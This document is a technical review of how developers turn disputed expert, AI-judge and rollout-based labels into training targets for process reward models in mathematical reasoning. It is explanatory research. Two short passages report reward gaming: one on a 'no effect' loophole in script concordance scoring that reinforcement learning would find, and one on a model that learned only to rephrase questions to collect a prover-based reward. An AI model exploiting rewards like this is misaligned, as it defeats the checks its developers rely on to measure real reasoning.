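When discussion doesn't settle which step caused a failure, an experiment sometimes can. For *TrajAudit*, annotators replaced the step they blamed with a corrected one, left everything before it unchanged, and let the agent continue. If the agent then succeeds, the original step probably contributed to the failure. It may not have been the only cause, because correcting a different step might also have led to success.

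### Steps that a program can check

Proof assistants such as Lean can remove the need for an annotator's opinion. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each inference follows from the stated assumptions and results already proved. For example, to cancel a factor from both sides of an equation, the writer has to prove that the factor isn't zero. Two annotators might both forget that condition, but the kernel won't accept the proof without it.

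Formal proof checking settles how much rigour a proof needs, because the kernel rejects any proof with an unmarked gap. It also separates a faulty step from the steps that rely on it. In Lean, a writer can mark one claim as unproved, and the kernel will still check whether the rest follows from it. In the earlier example, step 4 could pass as a valid deduction from x = 2 even though x = 2 is false.

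Passing the check establishes that the formal step is valid, but a step may fail because the writer left out a detail or chose the wrong lemma, not because the idea is wrong. A developer who labels every failed step "incorrect" will therefore penalise some good ideas. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal theorem expresses the original problem. If the translation accidentally adds an assumption, the kernel will accept a valid proof of an easier theorem.

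The effort of formalising has limited how many disputes this can settle. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) discusses Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. A journal published it, but many mathematicians side with Peter Scholze, who says it has a gap. A formal version could in principle decide the matter, but writing one requires understanding every detail of the argument, including the disputed part.

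Models have reduced this work, though not evenly. Dekoninck and colleagues compared formal and ordinary proofs on problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many problems in ordinary language as the best specialised model solved formally. The models date from 2025, so the size of the gap is out of date. Even so, a developer who rewards only formally checked steps may be training a model on a narrower set of problems than it can solve.

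Ospanov and colleagues describe kernel checks as an objective alternative to grading proofs written in ordinary language, where their two experts gave different scores to 42% of the solutions. But people can still disagree about the merits of a checked proof. In *PriorProof* (2026), three raters compared pairs of formal proofs to decide which used the more novel technique, and they were unanimous on 49 of the 76 pairs (Fleiss's kappa 0.519). A developer who wants to reward originality or elegance as well as validity therefore depends on disputed labels.

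The same kind of check takes less work for programs. If a model claims that a variable equals 12 after the third pass through a loop, a developer can run the program and look. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) uses this method to reward correct claims about a program's intermediate states. The check is exact by construction, whereas GPT-4o judged only 72.6% of such claims correctly. But running the program can't show whether the model had a good reason to choose that loop, so a human or a model must still judge that part of the reasoning.

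## Turning several experts' labels into one target

A program can check only some steps, so developers still collect labels from several experts and have to combine them into one training target per step. The method they choose matters most when the labels conflict, such as when three experts accept a step and one rejects it.

| Method | Training target for this step |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 |
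| Vote share | 0.75 |
| Dawid–Skene, if half of all steps are correct and each expert is wrong 25% of the time | 0.90 |
| Adjudication | 0 or 1, after discussion |
| Dropping contested steps | none |

### Majority vote

Majority vote takes the labels for a step, usually an odd number, and returns the most common one. Suppose each rater is wrong on 25% of steps, the rate that the simplest model gives for a kappa of 0.25. A three-rater vote is wrong when at least two raters are wrong, which happens on 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6% of steps. A five-rater vote is wrong on 10.4%.

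The gain depends on the raters making different mistakes. Suppose instead that 20% of steps mislead everyone, and that each rater independently gets 6.25% of the remaining steps wrong. Each rater is still wrong on 25% of steps, but the majority of three is wrong on 20.9% and the majority of five on 20.2%. Adding more raters cannot bring the error below 20%.

Combining the verdicts of several AI judges is similar to combining experts' labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

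Kohli converts the shared errors into a number of effective votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 count as 2.2 effective votes. Ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8, but that estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it does not reveal whether two particular experts share a habit.

Effective votes measure redundancy, so a panel with fewer of them can still be more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The three models together had 1.4 effective votes, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had 3.8 effective votes but was right 91.5% of the time.

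Majority vote also discards the size of the majority. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images*, three raters split two to one on 53% of 1,018 images. Training a model on the majority labels would give those images' labels the same certainty as unanimous ones.

### Dawid–Skene

The Dawid–Skene method, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, gives more weight to raters who seem more reliable. It requires a record of who gave each label. Over repeated rounds of calculation, it estimates the probability that each step is correct and the rates at which each rater accepts correct steps (*a*) and incorrect steps (*f*). *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) describes this two-label version, with seizure detectors in place of human raters.

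1. Guess which steps are correct, usually by majority vote.
2. Use the guess to estimate the prevalence π and each rater's *a* and *f*.
3. For each step, multiply together the chances that each rater would have given the observed label if the step were correct. Call the product L₁. Do the same on the assumption that the step is incorrect, and call that L₀. The probability that the step is correct is πL₁ / [πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀].
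4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guess, and stop when the numbers settle.

Suppose raters A, B and C have labelled 40 steps.

| Labels | Number of steps | Majority verdict | Probability correct after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accept | 10 | correct | 0.995 |
| Only C rejects | 6 | correct | 0.97 |
| Only B rejects | 2 | correct | 0.70 |
| Only A rejects | 2 | correct | 0.70 |
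| Only A accepts | 2 | incorrect | 0.30 |
| Only B accepts | 2 | incorrect | 0.30 |
| Only C accepts | 6 | incorrect | 0.03 |
| All reject | 10 | incorrect | 0.005 |

The majority calls 20 of the 40 steps correct. A accepts 18 of those 20 and 2 of the other 20, so A's acceptance rates are 0.9 and 0.1. B's rates are the same. C accepts 14 of the first 20 and 6 of the others, so C's rates are 0.7 and 0.3.

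When only C rejects a step, the labels have probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243 if the step is correct and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007 if it is incorrect. The step is therefore correct with probability 0.243/0.250, or 97%, so C's objection barely counts. When only B rejects a step, the products are 0.063 and 0.027, and the probability is 70%. Both steps have a two-to-one majority, but a majority that relies on C is much weaker evidence that the step is correct. The next round lowers C's *a* from 0.70 to about 0.65, which further reduces C's influence.

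But C may be the best of the three. Suppose A and B trained together and overlook the same kind of error, and C is right on all 12 steps where C disagrees with them. The labels would be the same, so Dawid–Skene would still get those 12 steps wrong, as majority vote would, and would assign 97% confidence to each wrong label. The four-dermatologist consensus described earlier was computed with Dawid–Skene, so it probably gave less weight to dermatologist 4's labels for pigment network, whether or not they were right.

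The method fails here because it assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. It also ignores how hard each case is, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension, GLAD, that sets the chance of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. A rater with an α of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and half the time when β is 0. GLAD allows for hard steps on which everyone guesses, but not for steps on which most experts make the same mistake.

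In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene did better than majority vote on one data set (89.5% against 88.7%), worse on another (70.7% against 72.0%) and about the same on two more. The raters in these tests were models with strongly correlated errors, so Dawid–Skene may do better with experts whose mistakes differ.

### Networks that learn each annotator's errors

Dawid–Skene uses the labels but not the steps themselves. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) train the classifier and estimate the annotators' errors together. The classifier outputs a probability for each possible true label. Each annotator has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that person gives each label for each true label. Multiplying the probabilities by the matrix predicts the annotator's label, and training adjusts the classifier and the matrices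 to match the labels the annotators actually gave.

Suppose the classifier gives a step a 0.8 probability of being correct, and a lenient annotator accepts 95% of correct steps and 50% of incorrect ones. The predicted chance that the annotator accepts the step is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, so the classifier learns less from an acceptance than it would from a strict annotator's.

If the model is trained only to match the labels, the classifier could learn the annotators' habits itself, and the estimated matrices could show every annotator as nearly perfect. Tanno and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the matrices' diagonal entries, which are the annotators' rates of giving the right label. With two labels, each matrix's diagonal entries add up to 1 + J, where J is Youden's index, so the penalty pushes each annotator's estimated J as low as the labels allow. They prove that this recovers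 the true matrices if the model reproduces every annotator's pattern of labels exactly and the annotators are right often enough on average, which with two labels means an average J above zero.

The method can work with a single label per item, which helps when experts are expensive. In tests on simulated annotators and heart ultrasound images, it matched or beat earlier methods. But it assumes that annotators err independently and that their error rates do not depend on the image, so it cannot correct a habit they all share, such as accepting any confidently worded step.

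### What a model learns from a 3-to-1 split

The simplest soft label is the share of experts who accepted the step. If the target is 0.75 and the model predicts p, the usual training loss is −0.75 log p − 0.25 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.75. So the model learns to predict what share of experts would accept a step like this one.

The share of experts who call a step correct can differ from the probability that it is correct. If half of all steps are correct and four independent experts are each wrong 25% of the time, a 3-to-1 vote in favor of a step is nine times as likely when the step is correct as when it is incorrect, so the probability that it is correct is 0.90. If the experts are each wrong only 10% of the time, that probability is 0.99. The vote share is 0.75 in both cases. The vote share is the better target when the experts hold different standards and the developer wants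 to represent that spread, because the probability that a step is correct then has no clear meaning.

Four votes also give a poor estimate of how divided experts are. If experts in general are evenly divided, a panel of four will split 3 to 1 in favour a quarter of the time. This noise tends to cancel when averaged over many similar steps, but a rare kind of step may appear only once.

Hard votes also hide each expert's own doubt. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) give the example of annotators who are all 51% sure of one label and 49% sure of another. They all vote for the first label, so its vote share is 100%. Collins and colleagues instead asked 248 people for probabilities on small, ambiguous photographs. They then trained image classifiers on either probabilities from about six people per image or hard votes from about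 51.

Classifiers trained on the six people's probabilities predicted held-out vote shares almost as well as those trained on the 51 votes. Their prediction errors, measured by the training loss, were 1.37 and 1.33, against 2.03 for classifiers trained on single hard labels. Stating probabilities took each person longer, so the time saved was proportionally smaller than the reduction in people. For step labels, where a panel may have only two or three experts, asking each expert for a probability such as "60% sure" could still be worth the extra seconds.

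### Partial credit from a panel

Medical educators have long scored reasoning against the answers of experts who disagree. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes an exam on reasoning in uncertain situations. Each question gives a case, a hypothesis and a new finding, and the candidate rates how the finding affects the hypothesis, from −2 to +2. Mehandru and colleagues' emergency-room benchmark uses the same scale.

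The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* gives an example with ten experts. Six choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, so those answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points. If three experts accept a step and one rejects it, "correct" would earn 1 point and "incorrect" would earn a third of a point.

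As a training reward, this differs from a soft label. A model maximises its score by always giving the panel's most popular answer, so it learns nothing about how divided the panel was. But the reward usefully reduces the penalty for mistakes on contested questions. If the panel is evenly split between two answers, both earn full credit, and training doesn't push the model towards either one.

The scoring has a known loophole. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, calculated the score a candidate would get by answering 0, "no effect", to every question. On a radiation-oncology test, the score was 52.2%, slightly above the real medical students' average of 51.6%. On neurology and surgery tests, it was 53.2% and 51.7%, well below the real averages of about 68%. Real candidates showed no sign of using this strategy,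 but reinforcement learning would reward a model for finding it.

Lubarsky and colleagues could make the trick fail by removing most of the questions where 0 was the panel's favourite answer. But those questions also test whether a candidate can recognise irrelevant information, and language models seem to need that test. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a 2025 study of ten models on 750 of these questions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67.8%, below senior residents, and the reasoning models overused the extreme answers. The models are old, but the test is still in use. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its 30 medical benchmarks.

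A high score shows only agreement with the panel. Lubarsky and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends panels of at least 15 members for important exams. Few developers could afford to have 15 experts label every reasoning step.

### Adjudication

In adjudication, experts discuss their disagreements or refer them to someone else. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) describes a procedure for grading diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. Two specialists graded each image independently. They then took turns revising their grades, each seeing the other's grade and comments. If they still disagreed after each had graded the image three times, a senior specialist decided independently.

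Discussion can find cases that a vote misses. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), the majority vote of three retina specialists missed 11.9% of the patients whom the same panel, after discussion, judged to have at least moderate disease. This comparison treats the grade after discussion as correct, so it cannot show how often discussion led the panel to a wrong grade. Still, when a specialist points to a tiny haemorrhage, colleagues can check for themselves.

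The extra effort doesn't always change the trained model's score much. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* compares two ways to settle disputes over which cells in a tumour were dividing: discussion between the original pathologists, and a deciding vote by a third. The total numbers of dividing cells differed by 30, or 0.22%. Two models, each trained and tested on one set of labels, had F1 scores of 0.790 and 0.791 (F1 combines missed cells and false alarms). Because each model was tested on labels made the same way as its training labels, the similar scores don't show which labels were more accurate.

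The quality of a final decision depends on the information behind it. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum specialists worked from full charts and X-rays, and a third settled the seven cases they still disagreed on. Because of data-protection rules, the third saw only written summaries, and so decided the hardest cases with less evidence than the first two had. A senior mathematician who judges a disputed step without reading the rest of the proof could face the same problem.

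### Predicting which cases experts will dispute

Most steps in a large data set have only one label, so nobody knows which of them a second expert would dispute. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict disagreement between experts from retinal photographs. More than 20% of the images had grades that conflicted on whether the patient needed a specialist.

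Raghu and colleagues score disagreement as the chance that two grades drawn at random from those given to an image will differ, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared vote shares. A 3-to-1 split scores 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. They trained a network to predict this score directly, and its AUC for picking out disputed images was 78.1%. The best version of a two-stage approach, which trains a classifier to predict the vote shares and then calculates the score from them, reached 76.6%.

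They also prove why predicting disagreement directly should be more accurate when doctors have information that the network lacks. Suppose two equal-sized groups of patients have identical-looking images, but doctors who have read the medical histories unanimously refer one group and unanimously clear the other. A classifier given only the images predicts a 50–50 split, which implies a disagreement score of 0.5. The true score is zero for every patient, so the direct predictor learns to predict zero.

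A developer could use such a predictor to decide which reasoning steps need a second labeller. It would not flag mistakes that all the experts share. A high score also doesn't mean that a case has no right answer. Raghu and colleagues show two images that received the same grade after discussion, though the initial grades were unanimous for one and widely spread for the other.

The score also doesn't account for the number of votes. In *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2021) note that a 1-to-1 split and a 3-to-3 split both score 0.5, although an even split among six doctors is much better evidence of a real dispute than one between two. They therefore multiply the score by a factor that grows with the number of votes for the least popular answer.

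### Dropping contested cases

The simplest use of a disagreement score is to discard everything above a threshold. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) does this during reinforcement learning. Two AI judges grade each rollout against a list of criteria. If their grades differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, the rollout's reward is replaced with the average reward of the remaining rollouts in its group. This makes its GRPO advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

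On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, training on the plain average of two judges' grades scored 0.307, below the 0.338 from training on the better judge's grades alone. Dropping the 5% of rollouts with the largest disagreements raised the average's score to 0.347. With a different pair of judges and an average that gave more weight to the more certain grade, dropping the rollouts with the largest disagreements raised the score from 0.330 to 0.364.

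The threshold mattered a great deal in a test on 1,000 of the conversations.

| Gap between judges that triggers dropping | Rollouts dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0% | 0.314 |
| Over 35% of the scale | 2% | 0.273 |
| Over 30% | 5% | 0.330 |
| Over 25% | 9% | 0.301 |
| Over 15% | 14% | 0.251 |

There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% of rollouts should do harm when dropping 5% helps. Random variation between training runs may explain much of the pattern, and the published confidence intervals account only for variation in which test conversations were chosen. The 30% threshold was also chosen using conversations from the final test, which biases the results in its favour. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Liu, Harrington and colleagues chose the threshold on separate questions and trained five times. They scored 0.412, against 0.406 for the best single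 judge, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence for dropping rollouts is promising but limited, and it concerns AI judges rather than human experts.

The cases experts disagree about are seldom a random sample. In ProcessBench, for example, experts were unanimous much less often about flawed solutions than about sound ones. Suppose a developer starts with a set of solutions, half of them flawed, and keeps only those the experts agree on. At the rates for Omni-MATH, ProcessBench's hardest set, only 37% of the remaining solutions would be flawed, and their errors would be the ones every expert could see. A PRM trained on these solutions would have few subtle errors to learn from, and a test set filtered the same way would not reveal the weakness.

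In medicine, the cases lost to filtering can be the dangerous ones. Ju and colleagues warn that filters tend to remove rare diseases, because the model can confuse rare cases with wrongly labelled ones. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that a dropped rollout may be one in which a single judge correctly noticed a safety problem. With zero advantage, that rollout does not train the model to avoid the problem.

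Ju and colleagues instead begin training on the images the experts agreed on, then gradually add the rest, giving less weight to labels that look doubtful. For reasoning steps, a developer could likewise give contested labels less weight in training, send those with serious consequences to adjudication, and keep some in the test set with every expert's vote.

### When known answers can show who is reliable

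A few trusted labels can help show which experts are right when comparing the experts with one another cannot. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines two AI classifiers' labels using the Dawid–Skene method, starting the calculation from 400 human labels instead of a majority vote. The human labels add necessary information because two raters' labels alone cannot determine their error rates, even with more cases without human labels. For reasoning steps, the trusted labels could come from a proof checker or from errors the developer planted. If an expert accepts 20 of 100 steps known to be wrong, the estimate of *f* is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.04.

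Knowing each rater's accuracy isn't enough to correct the mistakes that raters share. When Kohli weighted the nine judges by their measured accuracy, the panel improved only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also use the trusted examples to find out which judges make the same mistakes.

A checked final answer gives weaker evidence about the steps, and it is useful mainly when the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the key is right, the solution must contain a fault, and any expert who accepted every step missed it, whatever the other experts said. Counting these misses is a fair test of leniency, as long as the experts did not know the answer was wrong.

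A right answer does not show in the same way that the steps are correct. Many solutions that reach the right answer contain real errors, as about half did in ProcessBench's hardest set. If a developer lowered an expert's reliability score each time the expert rejected a step in such a solution, experts who found those errors would lose influence to colleagues who approve any solution with a right answer. The combined step labels would increasingly match the outcome reward, and that agreement would look like proof of their quality.

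A biopsy has a similar limit. It can show whether a dermatologist's pattern labels help predict cancer, but not whether a spoke-wheel was visible, so a dermatologist who marks the pattern whenever a lesion looks malignant would do well on that test. The reasoning becomes fully circular when the "verified" diagnosis is the panel's own opinion, as it was for the 113 lesions without a biopsy. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* reduces part of this problem by comparing each of six experts with the majority of the other five, so nobody's own vote counts in their favour. Experts will still score better if they share the others' mistakes than if they avoid them.

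## Step labels computed from final answers

A single checked answer is weak evidence about the steps before it, but a developer can collect many answers that continue from the same step. In *Monte Carlo labelling*, the developer cuts a solution off after a step, has a model finish it several times, and records the share of continuations that reach the right answer. This gives every step a label without an expert reading it. The best-known data set built this way, Math-Shepherd, contains about 445,000 solutions.

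Suppose the model reaches the right answer in 6 of 8 continuations from just before a step, but in 3 of 8 from just after it. Its estimated chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.375. The standard error of a share p based on n continuations is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.15 before the step and 0.17 after it. The standard error of the difference is √(0.15² + 0.17²) = 0.23, so the drop is only 1.6 standard errors. If the model had a 50% chance of success both before and after the step, a drop at least this large would appear about one time in ten.

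Cutting the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take about 200 continuations at each point. Few developers can run that many. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that even eight continuations per step add up to 80 for a ten-step solution.

A developer can use the share of continuations that succeed as the training target or turn it into a yes-or-no label. A step usually gets the label "correct" if at least one continuation succeeds. If the model has a 10% chance of success after a step, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the step is labeled "incorrect" even if it is sound. In the other 57% of cases, the step is labeled "correct" even if it is wrong and the model had to repair it.

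### A chance of success under one model

More continuations would reduce the sampling error, but the share still wouldn't measure whether the step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a PRM should judge the current step, whereas Monte Carlo labels estimate how likely a particular model is to succeed from there. If a step correctly reduces a problem to a difficult integral, a weak model may fail every time from that point, while a strong one may succeed every time.

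*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind of error. In a solution that involves finding the prime factors of 10101, one step treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. A continuation that later factors 481 correctly can still reach the right answer, so the false step can appear sound. In another solution, a step correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, but the same PRM gave it only 40.3. Xie and colleagues attribute scores like this to continuations that go wrong later.

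Ding and colleagues studied these errors by comparing four models' Monte Carlo labels with ProcessBench's human labels. Labels that placed the first error too early came mostly from problems the model seldom solved, where it failed even after sound steps. For a strong mathematics model, labels that placed the error too late came mostly from problems it usually solved, because it could repair mistakes. Using a stronger model therefore reduces the number of labels that are too early but can increase the number that are too late.

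This may explain why larger models did not produce better labels in Xie and colleagues' tests, which used eight continuations per step and compared the yes-or-no labels with human labels from PRM800K. Labels from seven models matched the human ones on 61% to 67% of steps. The match was 63% for a general model with 32 billion parameters and 66% for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. If correct and incorrect steps were equally common and both kinds of error equally likely, labels that were right 65% of the time would have a Youden's index of 0.30. Two experts with that accuracy, making independent errors, would have a kappa of only 0.09.

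### Rollouts, AI judges and people as labellers

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on Monte Carlo labels, an AI judge's labels and human labels. The Monte Carlo and AI judge labels covered the same solutions, while the human labels came from PRM800K. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts one with no errors.

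| Source of labels | Training samples | Average F1 | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best average F1 with less than a third of the data. Monte Carlo labels did best on GSM8K, where few solutions with correct answers contain a faulty step, and worst on Omni-MATH, where about half do.

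The ranking reverses in the last column, though the differences are small and majority vote did better than all three PRMs, at 66.2%. Best-of-8 counts only the final answer, so rejecting a right answer reached by bad reasoning does not raise a PRM's score. On ProcessBench solutions of that kind, the PRM trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.8% for one trained on Math-Shepherd. A developer who chose between label sources by final accuracy alone could pick the one that produces the PRM worst at finding faulty steps.

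Monte Carlo scores also need a different rule for scoring a whole solution. If the model has an 80% chance of success after each of three steps, multiplying the scores gives 0.51, although the chance of success at the end is still 0.80. Each score already takes the rest of the solution into account. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked better than the product for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for those trained on labels from people or an AI judge.

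### Filtering and correcting the labels

To reduce the noise, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the AI judge placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. With a larger set, filtered from 3 million samples to 1.5 million, average F1 rose to 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the judge, a model ten times the PRM's size.

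Agreement between the judge and the continuations works as a filter because the two tend to make different mistakes. A judge can check a claim such as "481 is prime", while continuations show whether the step can lead to the correct answer. But both can miss a subtle error that the model later corrects, and the filter then keeps the wrong label. Because it drops steps on which the two disagree, the filter also removes many of the difficult steps a PRM could learn most from.

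After filtering, yes-or-no labels worked much better than the raw shares. The shares don't measure the probability that a step is correct, although they resemble the soft labels a developer might compute from a panel of experts. A correct step gets 0.4 if the model goes on to solve the problem 40% of the time.

Requiring more successes before calling a step correct also hurt results. The best rule was to reject a step only if all eight continuations failed. But *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that steps accepted on very few successes act like mislabelled ones, often because the model corrected itself later. Both findings can be true, because steps with few successes include both errors that the model later corrected and correct but difficult steps. Giving them all the same label mislabels one group, so it may be better to leave them out.

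Ding and colleagues adjusted the shares for the model's ability instead of adding a judge. They divided the success rate after a step by the model's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. If a model solves a problem half the time and succeeds after a certain step 40% of the time, the step's score becomes 0.8 instead of 0.4. They used this score for the steps just before and at the apparent first error, where mistakes in locating the error are most common, and yes-or-no labels elsewhere. They also labelled only problems that the model solved fairly often.

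To correct for repaired errors, Xie and colleagues had a small AI judge read each successful continuation and count it as a failure if it had reached the answer by revising the step in question. Average F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3, although the labels' agreement with human labels rose only from 66.5% to about 69% in a comparable test. The large gain from a small correction fits the earlier finding that patterned errors do more damage than random ones, since the judge removed one particular pattern of error.

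They then let the PRM revise its own training labels wherever its score differed from the label by more than a threshold, and retrained it. Three rounds raised F1 to 57.4. This method assumes that when a confident PRM disagrees with a label, the PRM is more often right. That is a bold assumption when about three in ten labels disagree with a human's, but the ProcessBench results support it for mathematics. In a field without trusted labels, nobody could tell whether the PRM was correcting errors or adding its own.

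| Labels used to train the PRM | Training samples | Average F1 | Omni-MATH: first error found | Omni-MATH: sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Monte Carlo, uncorrected (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Monte Carlo and AI judge agree (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | 55.2% | 83.0% |
| Adjusted for ability (Ding and colleagues) | 197,000 | 59.1 | 37.8% | 53.1% |
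| Repairs removed, labels revised (Xie and colleagues) | 128,000 | 57.4 | 32.9% | 61.9% |

Both correction methods slightly outperform human labels on average F1. But the last column shows that, on the hardest problems, the PRM from Ding and colleagues rejects almost half of the sound solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels rejects about one in seven. If used as a training reward, it would often penalise good reasoning. Only the agreement filter found many more errors while keeping false alarms low.

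### Rewarding progress

A developer who only wants more right answers may not need to know whether a step is correct. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a process reward should measure the step's advantage, which is the change it makes in the chance of success. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding advantage is safe. In the example with eight continuations, the estimated chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.375, so the step's estimated advantage is −0.375. Setlur and colleagues reject correctness as the target because a model may have to write trivial or even incorrect steps while it searches for an answer.

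The effect of step labels depends on which model's chance of success the developer measures. If the model in training writes the continuations, adding its advantages to the outcome reward gives the same update as using the outcome reward alone, because the training method already estimates those advantages. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate model, the *prover*.

A prover can be too strong or too weak to show whether a step helped. Suppose the model in training has a 20% chance of success before a step and 40% after it. One kind of prover makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the model's chance on a single attempt. With four attempts, the prover's chance rises from 59% to 87%, so the step scores 0.28. With 32 attempts, its chance is above 99.9% both before and after the step, so the step scores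 almost nothing. The step also scores almost nothing with a very weak prover, which fails both before and after it.

In reinforcement learning on models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding these advantages to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over the outcome reward alone. Training also reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The smaller model was the better prover for both models. When the researchers instead rewarded a strong prover's chance of success itself, the model learned only to rephrase the question, because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

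These gains show that answer-based step rewards can speed up learning, at least for the small models of 2024. Setlur and colleagues measured only final answers, so the gains do not show that the reasoning became sounder. A step earns a reward if it raises the prover's chance of reaching the correct answer, even if the step is false, and a true step that leaves that chance unchanged earns none.

### Process rewards without step labels

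Other researchers skip the continuations and use a network to infer the step scores. In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) train a verifier to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. A sharp fall in its confidence marks the first error. They tested this on arithmetic errors in which the two sides of an equation didn't match, flagging any step where confidence fell by half or more. This found 90% of the errors, and 85% of the flagged steps were errors. Such errors are among the easiest to recognise, so the result is weak evidence that the method can find faulty arguments.

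*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with even cruder labels, marking every step of a solution "correct" if the final answer is right and "incorrect" if it is wrong. Many of these labels are false, so the PRM can assign part of its probability to a third category, the buffer, instead of calling a step right or wrong, for example when a failed solution opens with a good step. Training randomly switches between counting and ignoring the buffer so that the PRM doesn't put everything in it. Average F1 was 53.0, against 28.9 for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels, so handling noise better apparently helped more than sampling eight continuations per step.

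*Implicit* PRMs also learn from whole solutions. They score a step by how much more likely its words are under the trained model than under a reference copy. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) extends this idea to agents, whose environment can respond unpredictably. But two well-known implicit PRMs scored only about 31 on ProcessBench, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that earlier methods of this kind often fail to locate errors. Its method trains a verifier by reinforcement learning on whole-solution labels, and the paper reports that this produces a strong PRM as a by-product.

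In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use neither step labels nor checked answers. They insert a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error, then measure the probability a language model assigns to these marks. They give the model several marked solutions together, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They then train a PRM to choose the error positions that make the marks most probable. The PRM's F1 averaged 48.4 across the four ProcessBench sets, compared with 37.2 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time.

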